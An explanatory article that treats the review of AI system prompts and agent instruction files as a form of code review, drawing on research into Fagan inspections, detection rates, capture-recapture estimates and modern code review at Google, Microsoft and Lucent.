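# Reviewing system prompts and agent specifications as a form of code review

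## What does it mean to review a prompt as if it were code?

A large language model is a program that continues a text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it can hold a conversation or write a program. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it run commands, search the web or edit files, and returns the results so that it can take its next step.

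Much of what such a system does depends on the system prompt, which its users never see. The developer places this text before the conversation to set the model's role, its rules and the tools it may use. Some of these rules are odd. In April 2026, Willison's *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* quoted a line from the system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The line barred the model from mentioning goblins, trolls, pigeons and several other creatures unless the user's question plainly called for them.

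Reviewing a prompt as if it were code means having a colleague read each change to it before the change takes effect. A system prompt is ordinary prose, but many developers store it with their program code and edit it the same way, a few lines at a time, with a record of each edit. Programmers have long reviewed each other's code changes, and researchers have measured what this catches since Michael Fagan of IBM published a formal inspection procedure in 1976. It is uncertain how much of that research applies to prompts. Very few people have run experiments on prompt review itself, so most of the numbers come from reviews of program code, and some from reviews of natural-language documents.

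### The texts under review

A system prompt is one kind of agent specification, which is any written text that governs an agent's behaviour. An agent often works under several specifications at once.

Programmers who use coding agents mostly encounter prompts as instruction files in a project's repository, the store that holds the project's files and their history. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format, which its official page describes as a README for agents, after the README file that introduces a project to human readers. The file typically lists the project's style rules and the commands for installing and testing the software, though the format requires no particular content. A large project can have many such files (OpenAI's main repository had 88). The file nearest to the code being edited takes precedence, and the user's chat instructions override them all.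 Someone who reviews only one file may therefore not have seen the rules that will apply.

Other coding tools have their own formats, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's agent Claude Code. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, studied 3,387 files from 1,000 repositories. Among the more popular repositories that had any such file, 42.2% kept two or more formats. One of these projects, the location tracker Dawarich, has instructions in AGENTS.md to check JavaScript formatting with a program called Prettier, but its CLAUDE.md requires a different program, Biome. The researchers compared 386 pairs of matching sections by hand and found that 16.1% would lead an agent to act differently depending on which file it followed. Not all of these differences are mistakes, since half of the 386 pairs concerned different parts of their projects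 and some differences may suit the particular tool.

Tool descriptions are shorter texts that each explain what one tool does and when the model should use it. Some developers store them separately, and others write them into the system prompt. A skill file holds instructions for one recurring kind of task. Anthropic's SKILL.md format packages these instructions with scripts and reference material, according to Codersera's company blog.

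Published behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, work differently. They state how a whole line of models should act, and they shape behaviour largely through training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the spec as a target for training and evaluation, with people as its main audience. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is written primarily for Claude and favours precision over ease of reading. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers.

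An edit to a system prompt takes effect in the next conversation that uses it, but an edit to the Model Spec reaches a model only when OpenAI trains on it, and then imperfectly. OpenAI says this is because training may lag behind the document, may accidentally teach something else, and cannot cover every situation. The company also usually writes the document to be up to three months ahead of its models. Writing about the version of October 29, 2026, Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI concedes its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A reviewer can therefore approve a correct sentence in the spec and still find that the model does something else.

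System prompts vary widely in size. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026), a study that used language models to look for faults in prompts, measured the system prompts of three coding agents in early 2026. Claude Code's had 1,490 lines and 78,000 characters (about 13,000 words, at six characters a word), Codex CLI's had 298 lines and 22,000 characters, and that of Google's Gemini CLI had 245 lines and 27,000 characters. Gemini CLI's prompt has fewer lines than Codex CLI's but more text, because its lines are about 50% longer on average, so advice about code that relies on line counts may not carry over to prompts. Gemini CLI's prompt also doesn't exist as a single document. Its developers keep it as fragments that a program assembles at run time, and Mason had to write software to put them together before anyone could read the whole prompt.

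Repository files are much shorter. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, found median lengths between about 335 and 535 words, depending on the tool, in a sample of 2,303 files. At the other extreme, Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put Anthropic's constitution at over 35,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), more than ten times as long as the published system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's model at the time.

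### A change and its approval

Version control is software, most often Git, that stores each saved state of a set of files together with who saved it, when, and usually why. Programmers call each saved state a commit. Since the software holds both the old text and the new, it can display a change as the lines that went out and the lines that came in, a display known as a diff. Suppose a shop runs a support agent, and an employee edits its system prompt. A reviewer would see something like this fictitious case:

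```
  ## Refunds
- Offer a refund to any customer who is unhappy with an order.
+ Offer a refund only if the order is less than 30 days old.
+ For older orders, open a ticket with the billing team.
```

The minus sign marks a line the author removed, and the plus signs mark lines the author added. The heading, which has no sign, is there for orientation. The three marked lines are the complete prompt change, but most of the questions it raises concern text that is not on the screen, such as whether the agent has a tool for opening tickets, or whether a paragraph 200 lines further down still promises refunds within 60 days.

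Real changes are often this small. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues show one that adds a heading marked "CRITICAL" and two lines telling the agent to write tests for each change and run them before committing. The median commit to a Claude Code instruction file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every tool in the study, so the files grow and little is removed. Between 59% and 67% of the files had more than one commit.

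On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, a programmer can open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the project. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes the process that usually follows, known as modern code review. The programmer explains the change, and one or more colleagues compare the new version with the old and comment on particular lines. They then accept the change, reject it, or send it back for rework, which starts another round. The process needs no meeting, and reviewers fit it in among their other work.

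It is unclear whether most prompt changes are reviewed this way. In the histories that Shanto and colleagues examined, the median instruction file had a single contributor, though other people may have read the edits. An employee at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, once changed the system prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, according to a post by Igor Babuschkin of xAI that Willison quotes. When Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed prompt text that, as Willison noticed, did not appear in the history of the prompts it had published on GitHub. Anyone who reviewed the public copy would have missed that text because the running system used a different prompt.

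The published specifications have a more elaborate process. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, people from across the company approve the final text, and the company keeps a public changelog. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version reorganised around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed it from outside by going through the diff. The main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach anyone what to do in a hard case. A diff shows where the new examples are, but the reader has to judge whether they are useful.

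### Counting what a review finds

A defect is a fault in the text under review that causes, or can cause, behaviour its author didn't intend. A leftover promise of 60-day refunds in the shop's prompt would be a defect. The changes that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected include a plainer example, in which someone corrected an installation command in an instruction file from `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup`.

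The definition depends on intention, which the text does not always reveal. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) compared the system prompts of two successive Claude models, using a copy of the newer one from a public collection of leaked prompts. The newer prompt no longer included a passage against encouraging users to rely too much on Claude. Breunig could only guess why, and an outsider cannot tell from the diff whether the deletion was deliberate or a defect.

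Four easily confused measures describe how a review went. The review rate is the amount of text a reviewer covers per hour. The detection rate is the share of the text's defects that the review finds. Precision is the share of reported defects that are real. Defect density is the number of defects found per unit of text, here per 1,000 lines. In the following made-up case, Reviewers A and B read the same prompt, in which a researcher has planted 20 defects. Reviewer C reads a different prompt of the same length that has only six defects.

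| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines read | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Defects present | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| Hours spent | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Problems reported | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| Real defects among them | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| **Review rate** (lines per hour) | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| **Detection rate** | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| **Precision** | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| **Defect density** (found per 1,000 lines) | 24 | 12 | 12 |

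Reviewer B raised no false alarms but missed 14 of the 20 defects. Reviewer C missed none, yet has the same defect density as B. Nobody knows the figure in the second row outside an experiment, so reports from working software teams often give a density instead. Density rises when reviewers do better work or when authors do worse work.

### Where the comparison with code strains

Comparing prompts to code is reasonable because prompt changes arrive as diffs, several people may add to the same file over months, and passages far apart can conflict. In Claude Code's prompt, Mason found a general instruction to always use TodoWrite, a task-list tool, and separate instructions never to use it while committing code. Programmers know this kind of fault well from large programs whose parts were developed separately.

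But a prompt is natural language, and it has no compiler. A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. Many projects also run automated tests, so some mistakes are caught before a colleague reviews the change. System prompts, as Mason puts it, have "no type checker, no linter, no test suite", the first two being programs that flag likely errors in code without running it. A model that meets the TodoWrite conflict follows one instruction or the other, and no error message appears. Developers can partly compensate with an evaluation suite, a fixed set of tasks on which they run the model and score it, and OpenAI has published one for the Model Spec. But someone has to build the suite, and it samples behaviour without checking the text. Prompt reviewers therefore probably face more defects than code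 reviewers do, and more elementary ones, though this is an inference.

The other difficulty is that a prompt's effect depends on the model it is given to. A programming language's definition fixes what a line of code does, and new versions rarely change that, but nothing comparable fixes the effect of a line in a prompt. OpenAI wrote the line about goblins for one model, GPT-5.5, and a reviewer who did not know how that model tended to behave could not have said whether the line was necessary or absurd.

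Instructions also go out of date as models change. The older of the two Claude prompts that Breunig compared specified how many searches to run for simple, medium and demanding questions. The newer one asks, in a single sentence, for as many as the answer needs and no more. Training can make an instruction unnecessary, but the old habit sometimes returns in a later model, as Claude's overuse of "honestly" did. The Model Spec once advised models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, which OpenAI explains its models now learn to do in training. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company removed outdated guidance for models that predate "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer.

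An instruction can do harm even when a model follows it faithfully. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which repository instruction files generally lowered coding agents' task completion rates and raised their running costs by more than 20%. The agents followed the files closely, so they explored more code and ran more tests than the tasks needed. A reviewer who checked those files for clear wording and correct commands might well have approved them.

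A prompt is in some ways closer to a requirements document than to code. Customers or analysts write requirements in ordinary language to describe what a system must do before anyone builds it. Neither a requirements document nor a prompt has a compiler, and an ambiguous term or a pair of conflicting clauses can spoil either one. Researchers have run inspection experiments on requirements documents since the 1990s, and these experiments are the best available check on findings that otherwise rest on code alone. However, an engineer who doesn't understand a requirement can ask the person who wrote it. A model that encounters two incompatible instructions during a task will often follow one and continue, so the prompt's author learns of the conflict only from the model's behaviour, if at all.

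## How does a Fagan inspection work, and what share of defects does it find?

Michael Fagan moved to software in 1971 from hardware engineering, where a mistake in a finished chip meant scrapping the batch and correcting the design. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) recalls that programmers regarded repairing defects as a normal part of the job, and that nobody knew how much of their time it took. He had small groups examine designs and code before testing. Over three and a half years he varied the number of inspectors and their roles, measured the effect of each change, and interviewed the people involved. The procedure he published in 1976 is much more elaborate than a pull request review. Its reported detection rate was 82%, a figure that is easy to misread.

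### Five steps and four roles

Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, has a team inspect each piece of software twice, once when the design is complete and again when the code first compiles cleanly. Four people make a good team. The moderator runs the inspection and should be a competent programmer with some special training, preferably from an unrelated project. The designer planned this part of the program, the coder wrote it, and the tester will test it. If one person has done two of these jobs, a programmer from a similar project fills the empty role. The team then goes through five steps:

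1. Overview. The designer explains to the whole team what the piece does and how it relates to the rest of the program. Code inspections can skip this step.
2. Preparation. Each member studies the documents alone, mainly to understand them. Members also look at which types of defect recent inspections found most often, and at checklists of clues to them.
3. Inspection. The team meets, and a "reader" explains the design or code in their own words while everyone looks for defects. The moderator reports the results in writing within a day.
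4. Rework. The designer or coder corrects the defects.
5. Follow-up. The moderator checks every correction and decides whether the team must meet again.

The reader is usually the coder, and has to cover every piece of logic and follow every branch at least once. Fagan doesn't measure the effect of the paraphrasing separately. It probably helps because the reader has to commit to one meaning, which the others can compare with their own. A reader of the shop's refund rule might say, "So if the order is 40 days old, the agent opens a ticket", and the tester might ask which tool it would use. Applying the method to prompts this way is an inference, though Fagan reports that teams have successfully inspected designs written in English prose, without giving a detection rate for them.

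During the meeting the team looks for defects but does not try to solve them. It pursues a question only until it recognises a defect. The moderator then records the defect's location and type, whether something is missing, wrong or superfluous, and whether the defect is major or minor. One of Fagan's sample lists includes a routine that runs one time too few, an instruction that copies the wrong bytes into a field for the year, and a design that makes no allowance for a full stop in a surname. If a remedy is obvious, the moderator notes it; otherwise the author works one out later. Fagan keeps the meeting to finding defects because, he argues, a team is most effective with one objective at a time. In 2002 he added that including even one more objective significantly lowers detection, citing experiments but giving no figures.

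If the author has reworked more than 5% of the material, the team must inspect all of it again. Below that, the moderator may check the corrections alone or call the team back. The rule exists because corrections often introduce new defects. In Claude Code's 1,490-line system prompt, the threshold would be about 75 lines. A single change to a prompt is rarely that large, so a team using the rule would rarely have to reread the whole text.

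Fagan also prescribed reading rates and limited meetings to two hours. He told managers never to use the results to judge a programmer's performance.

### Where the 82% comes from

Fagan calls defects "errors" and the detection rate "error detection efficiency". The 82% comes from a single COBOL program, which two programmers at the insurance company Aetna Life and Casualty wrote in 1975. The program had eight modules and 4,439 statements, not counting comments. Three to five people took part in each inspection.

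| Stage | Defects found per 1,000 statements | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Design and code inspections | 38 | 82% |
| Unit test and preparation for acceptance test | 8 | 18% |
| Acceptance test | 0 | 0% |
| First six months of use | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **46** | **100%** |

For the whole program this comes to roughly 170 defects out of 204. Those 170 were found in two inspections at different stages, so a team should not expect to find 82% by reading finished code once. The total of 204 excludes any defect that nobody had noticed after six months. If another ten per 1,000 statements had stayed hidden, the true rate would have been 38 out of 56, or 68%.

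Fagan also gives a lower figure for systems programming, the kind of work that produces operating systems, where design and code inspections together found about two thirds of all errors reported during development.

According to a footnote to the Aetna data, 51% of the defects found were logic errors, and most of these were missing logic rather than incorrect design. Fagan's sample checklist for design logic also emphasizes omissions, with 14 questions about missing items, four about wrong ones and one about superfluous ones. A reviewer who looks only at the changed lines in a diff is unlikely to notice an omission. That should apply to prompts as much as to code, though Fagan's evidence concerns programs. The Aetna inspectors also had design documents to consult, which many prompts lack.

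### Later figures from industry

*A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) collects similar rates from other companies. Inspections of a 6,000-line program at IBM found 93% of the defects discovered over the program's life. At the computer maker Bull HN, inspections found 70% of the defects known by the end of system testing. Like Fagan, both companies included defects that turned up after inspection in the total, and Bull's rate would fall if the total also included defects that customers reported after testing.

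*An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) describes 203 inspections at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds uncrewed spacecraft for NASA. JPL kept Fagan's rules but added a "third hour" after the meeting, in which the team could discuss solutions. Only 34 of the inspections were of code. The rest were of requirements, designs and test documents. An average inspection involved five people, covered 35 pages and took a total of 28 hours of staff time. It found about four major defects, which would make the system fail or miss a requirement, and 13 minor ones.

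These figures are defect densities, so they don't show what share of defects the inspections found. The researchers' fitted curve falls from about 1.7 defects per page in requirements documents to 0.3 in code. The requirements may have contained more defects, or inspectors may have found them more easily in prose. The averages describe inspections done properly, because the researchers left out 11 that had broken basic rules. For prompt reviewers, the more useful finding is that inspections of mostly written documents were productive, and that lack of clarity, incompleteness and inconsistency were among the most common defects.

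JPL's teams spent an average of 1.1 hours finding each defect and half an hour fixing it, whereas a recent JPL project had needed 5 to 17 hours to fix each one during formal testing. Many companies used such comparisons to justify inspections. Porter, Siy and Votta accept that inspections find defects, but argue that their benefits are "often overstated" and their costs understated.

They object to how some companies converted defects into savings. Some assumed that every defect an inspection found would otherwise have reached customers, although testing would have caught some of them. Others valued each defect at the average cost of finding one in testing. But many of the problems inspections find don't affect how the program runs, so testing would never find them. And testers usually run the same tests whether or not anyone has inspected the code, so finding 40 defects early doesn't save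 40 times the average cost. Much of the data was also 20 years old by 1995, and better tools had since made some defects cheap to find by machine.

Engineers at Hewlett-Packard, for example, calculated that 90 hours of inspection had saved a net 618 hours. They counted each of the 12 critical defects found as saving 20 hours of system testing, and each of the 78 lesser ones as saving six hours of maintenance. But on the same project, finding and fixing a defect through unit and module testing took about six hours. If each critical defect is counted as saving six hours instead, the net saving falls to 450 hours, which is still large. As for delays, Porter and his co-authors estimate that inspections lengthened one release of AT&T's telephone switching software from 60 weeks to 70, mostly because so many meetings were hard to schedule.

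The same reasoning should apply to prompts, although nobody in this debate studied them. If a team has a good evaluation suite, only the defects that the suite would have missed should count fully toward the value of a review.

### Estimating how many defects nobody found

Calculating a detection rate requires the total number of defects, which researchers get by planting defects, waiting for missed ones to surface, or comparing what different reviewers found.

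Planting defects in a program gives the clearest measure of what share an inspection finds. Porter, Siy and Votta describe an experiment by Knight and Myers in which 14 graduate students inspected a C program of more than 4,000 lines with 45 planted defects. The students found 30 of the defects, or 67%, in 66 hours of work. However, planted defects may be easier or harder to spot than the ones programmers make by accident.

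To estimate what share of defects an inspection had found, Fagan waited to see how many more surfaced later. Porter, Siy and colleagues considered this the most accurate method, but they could not use it in their field experiment at the telephone equipment company Lucent because the results arrive long after a project ends (*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, 1997). Some defects also never surface, and it can be hard to tell whether a late correction repairs an original mistake or meets a customer's new request.

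Capture-recapture needs no waiting. Biologists developed it to count animals: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In a review, the defects are the fish. Suppose a text contains *n* defects. One reviewer finds *a* of them, another finds *b*, and *q* defects are on both lists. If the two work independently and every defect is equally easy to find, the second reviewer should find the same share of the first reviewer's defects as of all defects:

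q / a = b / n

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

n = ab / q

The formula is simple, but it is unreliable when the numbers are small. Hatton (2008), in *Testing the Value of Checklists in Code Inspections*, had reviewers look for faults in a program of just 62 lines with about 26 known faults. Two of the pairs produced these results:

| | One pair | Another pair |
|---|---|---|
| Found by one member (a) | 12 | 17 |
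| Found by the other (b) | 13 | 8 |
| Found by both (q) | 3 | 5 |
| Different faults found by the pair | 22 | 20 |
| **Estimated total (ab / q)** | **52** | **27** |

The pairs did about equally well, finding 22 and 20 of the 26 or so faults. But the pair that found 22 would have estimated that 30 remained, when about four did. The pair that found 20 would have estimated seven, close to the actual six. The difference comes almost entirely from *q*, the number of faults both members of a pair found. In the first pair, one member found 12 faults and the other 13. If they had found six in common, the estimated total would have been exactly 26. One shared fault more or less can change the estimate by dozens when *q* is small, since four in common would have given 39, three gave 52, and two would have given 78.

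The assumptions behind the formula also fail in practice. Everyone finds the obvious defects, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Reviewers who look for different things overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. At Lucent, reviewers often found no defects in common, which made *q* zero and the formula useless, and the researchers gave up the method. Two people reviewing a ten-line prompt change will seldom find enough defects for a meaningful estimate. Capture-recapture has a better chance of working on a whole prompt in which each reviewer finds dozens of defects, but this is an inference from the arithmetic.

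### What more reviewers add

In Hatton's experiment, which mainly tested checklists, individual reviewers found 53% of the known faults on average, and pairs found 76%. If two reviewers each missed 47% of the faults independently, both would miss 22% (0.47 × 0.47), and together they would find 78%. The pairs came close to that, which means the second reviewer was not just finding the same easy faults again. However, the program was short enough for everyone to read closely, and a long text might give a different result.

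Adding inspectors helps less as their number grows. Porter, Siy and Votta describe an experiment in which nine teams of three students inspected a requirements document with 99 planted defects. The average team found 35%, and all nine together found 78%. If the teams had worked independently and all the defects had been equally hard to find, the nine teams would have found 98%. Some defects were evidently so hard to see that almost everyone missed them, but no defect was found by all nine teams. The exercise took 324 hours of work. Its results are among the more relevant ones for prompts because a requirements document, like a prompt, describes what a system should do.

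Studies of working teams are harder to interpret. At JPL, team inspections of code found about three times as many defects per page as audits by a single reviewer. But the two methods were not used on comparable code, because the audited code was all new and much of the inspected code was reused.

The Lucent experiment avoided this problem by assigning reviewers at random. Over 18 months, 11 experienced developers carried out 88 inspections of a compiler that their company was building, in pieces of about 300 lines. For each piece, the researchers randomly chose the team size (one, two or four reviewers) and whether one or two teams reviewed it. When there were two teams, they also randomly chose whether the code's author corrected the defects the first team found before the second team began. One of the researchers attended 125 of the 130 meetings. Since they couldn't know the true number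 of defects, they compared the density of defects found.

Teams of four found no more defects than teams of two, and single reviewers found fewer than either. Two people working separately found about as many as a team of two, and two teams of two found about as many as one team of four. Correcting the code between inspections brought no clear gain, and with two-person teams it doubled the median wait for the meeting from 10 working days to 20. The project stopped using single reviewers and intermediate corrections before the experiment ended.

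Teams of four did no better than teams of two, which is odd because individuals in both found about the same number of defects in preparation, with little overlap, so the larger teams should have brought longer lists to the meeting. The researchers noticed that larger teams dismissed more of the reported problems at the meeting, and suspected that some of these were real defects. The comparison is also small, with 26 inspections by two people and 13 by four. Simulations suggested that the researchers could detect a difference of about 7.5 percentage points between methods, but only if the pieces of code contained fairly similar numbers of defects.

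In the same experiment, only 18% of the problems recorded at the meetings were faults in function or efficiency. Another 60% led only to changes in style or readability, and the author changed nothing in response to the remaining 22%. Precision was therefore 18% if just the faults count as defects, or 78% if style and readability problems count too. Faults and readability problems are harder to separate in a prompt, because wording that confuses a human reader may also change what the model does.

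Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) reanalysed the same data in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* to find out why the number of defects found differed so much between inspections. The size of the code, its function within the compiler, and the presence of two particular reviewers accounted for nearly half of the variation. Team size, the number of teams and intermediate corrections together accounted for about 2%, and none had a statistically significant effect. They concluded that companies would gain more from better ways of reading than from rearranging the process.

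This conclusion is fair, with some qualifications. Longer code contains more defects, so the effect of size partly reflects how many there were to find and is little evidence of how well anyone looked. A component's function was also correlated with who wrote it and when. The effect of the two reviewers is stronger evidence that people matter. It also casts some doubt on the poor result for single reviewers, because only seven inspections had one reviewer, and one of the two influential reviewers did none of them. Once the researchers allowed for differences in code and reviewers, team size no longer made a significant difference.

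### The dispute over meetings

Fagan expected a team to find most defects in the meeting. He thought preparation would reveal a few glaring ones and the group would find the rest, achieving more together than its members could separately. When Lawrence Votta of AT&T asked colleagues what made inspections effective, 79% mentioned this kind of synergy.

Researchers test the belief by measuring meeting gains, the share of an inspection's defects that nobody had found before the meeting. Watts Humphrey, in a 1989 book on managing software development, put this share at about 25%. Votta measured only about 5% in design inspections at AT&T. The later Lucent experiment, in which Votta also took part, found 30% in code inspections.

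McCarthy, Porter and colleagues looked for the reason in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (1995). Developers told them that some people search for defects during preparation and use the meeting to report what they found. Others follow Fagan's plan and only familiarise themselves with the code beforehand, which leaves most of the defects for the meeting. High meeting gains at Lucent were associated with particular developers. Usable notes existed for about 40% of the inspections, and in these only 30% of the meeting gains came from a visible group discussion. Many of the other gains may have come from reading the code a second time.

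A high meeting gain therefore doesn't prove that a meeting is worthwhile, since the same people might have found as much by spending the time searching alone. McCarthy and colleagues tested this with 21 graduate students in teams of three, who inspected requirements documents for a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control. The researchers counted 42 naturally occurring defects in one document and 26 in the other. Teams that only familiarised themselves with the document before looking for defects in a meeting, as Fagan prescribes, found 19% of the defects. Teams that searched individually and then met found 23%, and teams that searched individually twice and never met found 46%.

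The true gap is probably smaller than the gap between these averages. There were only 13 inspections, and the methods were unevenly spread over the documents. Four of the five inspections without a meeting used the water-level document, where teams generally found more, while four of the five in Fagan's style used the other. On the water-level document alone, inspections without a meeting found 47% of defects, those in Fagan's style found 38%, and individual search followed by a meeting found 29%. Inspections without a meeting found the largest share on both documents. Most of the text was in a formal tabular notation, so even this experiment is only a partial guide to inspecting prose.

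Meetings can still improve precision. At Lucent, inspection teams used them to discard about a quarter of the problems that reviewers had noted in preparation, so the author didn't have to investigate them. The student experiment didn't measure this benefit because it counted only real defects. Fagan never dropped the meeting from his method, and in 2002 he still called inspections "a team sport".

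## What does modern code review find, and what does it miss?

Fagan's inspections never became common in industry. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, attribute this to complaints about the time they took and the difficulty of scheduling meetings. Open-source projects, whose members seldom meet, developed a lighter method. An author emails a change to the project's mailing list, anyone interested comments, and the author revises it until the others accept it. The projects insist that a change be small, complete and independent of other work, because reviewers don't want to read half-finished code or a bug fix mixed with new indentation. Some projects let trusted developers add a change before it is reviewed. On Apache and Subversion, a core developer can also post a change with a deadline, and the project treats silence as approval.

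Companies use a similar process, but run it through review tools instead of email.

### What disappeared with the meeting

Fagan wanted a team of four, but modern code review, as Davila and Nunes describe it, needs only an author and a reviewer. No one paraphrases the code aloud, and no moderator checks the corrections or decides whether the change needs another reading. Reviewers have no separate preparation step and no prescribed reading rate. The tool shows when they approved a change but not how long they spent reading it.

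Teams that use modern code review often don't keep a list of defects. For the open-source projects they studied, Rigby and colleagues had to count the issues that people discussed, which include questions and false alarms. Without a list of defects, a team can't prepare for reviews by studying past ones, as Fagan's inspectors did, and can't easily tell whether its reviews are improving.

Modern code review is much faster than inspection. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analysed about nine million reviewed changes at Google from 2014 to 2016. The median change was 24 lines long, compared with about 300 lines for an inspection at Lucent, and more than a tenth of changes affected a single line. The median number of reviewers was one, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more. The median review took less than four hours, whereas two-person teams at Lucent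 typically waited 10 working days just for the meeting. Google's developers spent about three hours a week reviewing. On most changes the reviewer wrote only the approval, which could mean the change was fine or the reviewer missed something.

Software also helps Google's reviewers by running the relevant tests before a change goes in and showing results from more than a hundred automatic analysers in the review tool.

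### What reviewers comment on

*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) covers nine reviews at a company that makes engineering design software and 23 reviews by students. The company kept no detailed record of what its reviewers found, so Mäntylä sat in on the nine reviews and recorded the discussions. The company had a checklist of 90 items, but some employees didn't know it existed. For the student reviews, the researchers used the defect lists from those reviews. Both groups still met to discuss the code, so these reviews fall somewhere between a Fagan inspection and a pull request.

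The findings fell into three groups: functional defects, "evolvability defects", and false alarms. A functional defect may make the program fail when it runs. An evolvability defect, or maintainability problem, makes the code harder to understand or change, more error-prone, or less compliant with the team's standards.

| | Company | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 9 | 23 |
| Findings, including false alarms | 388 | 371 |
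| **Share of findings, without false alarms** | | |
| Functional defects | 23% | 15% |
| Maintainability problems | 77% | 85% |
| **Share of maintainability problems** | | |
| Structure | 55% | 44% |
| Names, comments and other documentation | about a third | almost half |
| Layout | about 10% | about 10% |

The inspections at Lucent had almost the same split. Without the false alarms, 77% of the problems recorded there concerned style or readability.

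These are shares of what reviewers found, not detection rates. A review could find four maintainability problems for every functional defect and still catch all the functional defects. In both settings the authors had tested their code before review, so they had probably already removed many functional defects. The classification seems sound. Mäntylä counted doubtful cases as functional defects, and when Lassenius separately classified 95 of the findings, the two agreed on 82% of them.

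Maintainability problems can also be serious. Only about a tenth of them concerned layout, and more than half of those at the company concerned structure, such as functionality in the wrong module. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments that compared programs that did the same thing, in which programmers took 28% to 36% longer to extend or correct the version that was harder to maintain.

Programmers review code mainly to find defects. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird asked 873 programmers at Microsoft in 2012 why they review code. Finding defects was the top reason for 44%, and improving the code was the top reason for 39%. The researchers also sorted 570 comments from the company's review tool by hand. Only 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as making code more readable or removing unused code. Most of the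 defects were small logic errors. Six comments raised a high-level problem, and five concerned security.

The 44% is a share of people and the 14% is a share of comments, so they don't measure the same thing. The sample also included only discussions with at least two comments, which left out defects that a reviewer pointed out once and the author fixed without replying. But the developer interviews agree with the counts. One senior developer had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on the formatting but missed security or data model problems. Another complained that some reviewers focus on formatting mistakes because they are easy to find.

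An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced code review chiefly to make developers write code that others could understand. Finding defects was never the main purpose. The researchers surveyed 44 developers about one recent change each. All of them considered code review valuable in general, but only two said that the comments had found a bug. Two answers are far too few to estimate how often review finds bugs, or to show that it hardly ever does. Even a rate of one change in 22 could be worth the effort, because Google's developers made about 20,000 changes a day and review would catch bugs in about 900 of them.

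### How experienced reviewers read a change

Bacchelli and Bird think reviewers find few serious defects because they don't understand the changes well enough. The programmers they surveyed rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding. Of them, 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said people who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more detailed. The second most common kind of comment in the review tool was questions and answers about what a change was for.

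In *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud through 25 real reviews. In 23 of them, the reviewer began by gathering context, mainly from the author's description, the bug report or feature request behind the change, and any earlier discussion. In the other two, the reviewer already knew the background. Reviewers used this context to form an idea of what the change should look like, then compared the actual code with the solution they expected and the one they considered ideal.

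The reviewers read most changes of up to about 180 lines from top to bottom. With larger changes, some reviewed the easy parts first, some started at the core of the change and traced its effects, and some split the change into pieces. In two reviews, a reviewer who had split the change reread all of it at the end to check that it was consistent. In four reviews, the reviewer also tried out the changed program.

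Even these reviewers didn't always try to understand everything. Sometimes they looked only at the parts in their own field, stopped partway, or skimmed the change and relied on other evidence. One said that for a very large change, passing tests were enough to show that existing behaviour was intact. Reviewing a large prompt change this way requires a good evaluation suite, which many prompts don't have.

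The researchers chose people with long experience or a reputation as excellent reviewers, but did not measure how many defects these reviewers found. The study therefore describes what skilled reviewers do and does not show which of their habits work best.

### Does review reduce the defects that reach users?

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, examined whether code review affects finished software. They studied two releases of Qt, a framework for building applications, and one each of VTK and ITK, toolkits for graphics and image analysis. For each component (a directory of code), they calculated coverage, the share of its changes that were reviewed, and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They then used regression to estimate how defects varied with coverage, holding constant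 other factors such as the component's size, earlier defects and number of occasional contributors.

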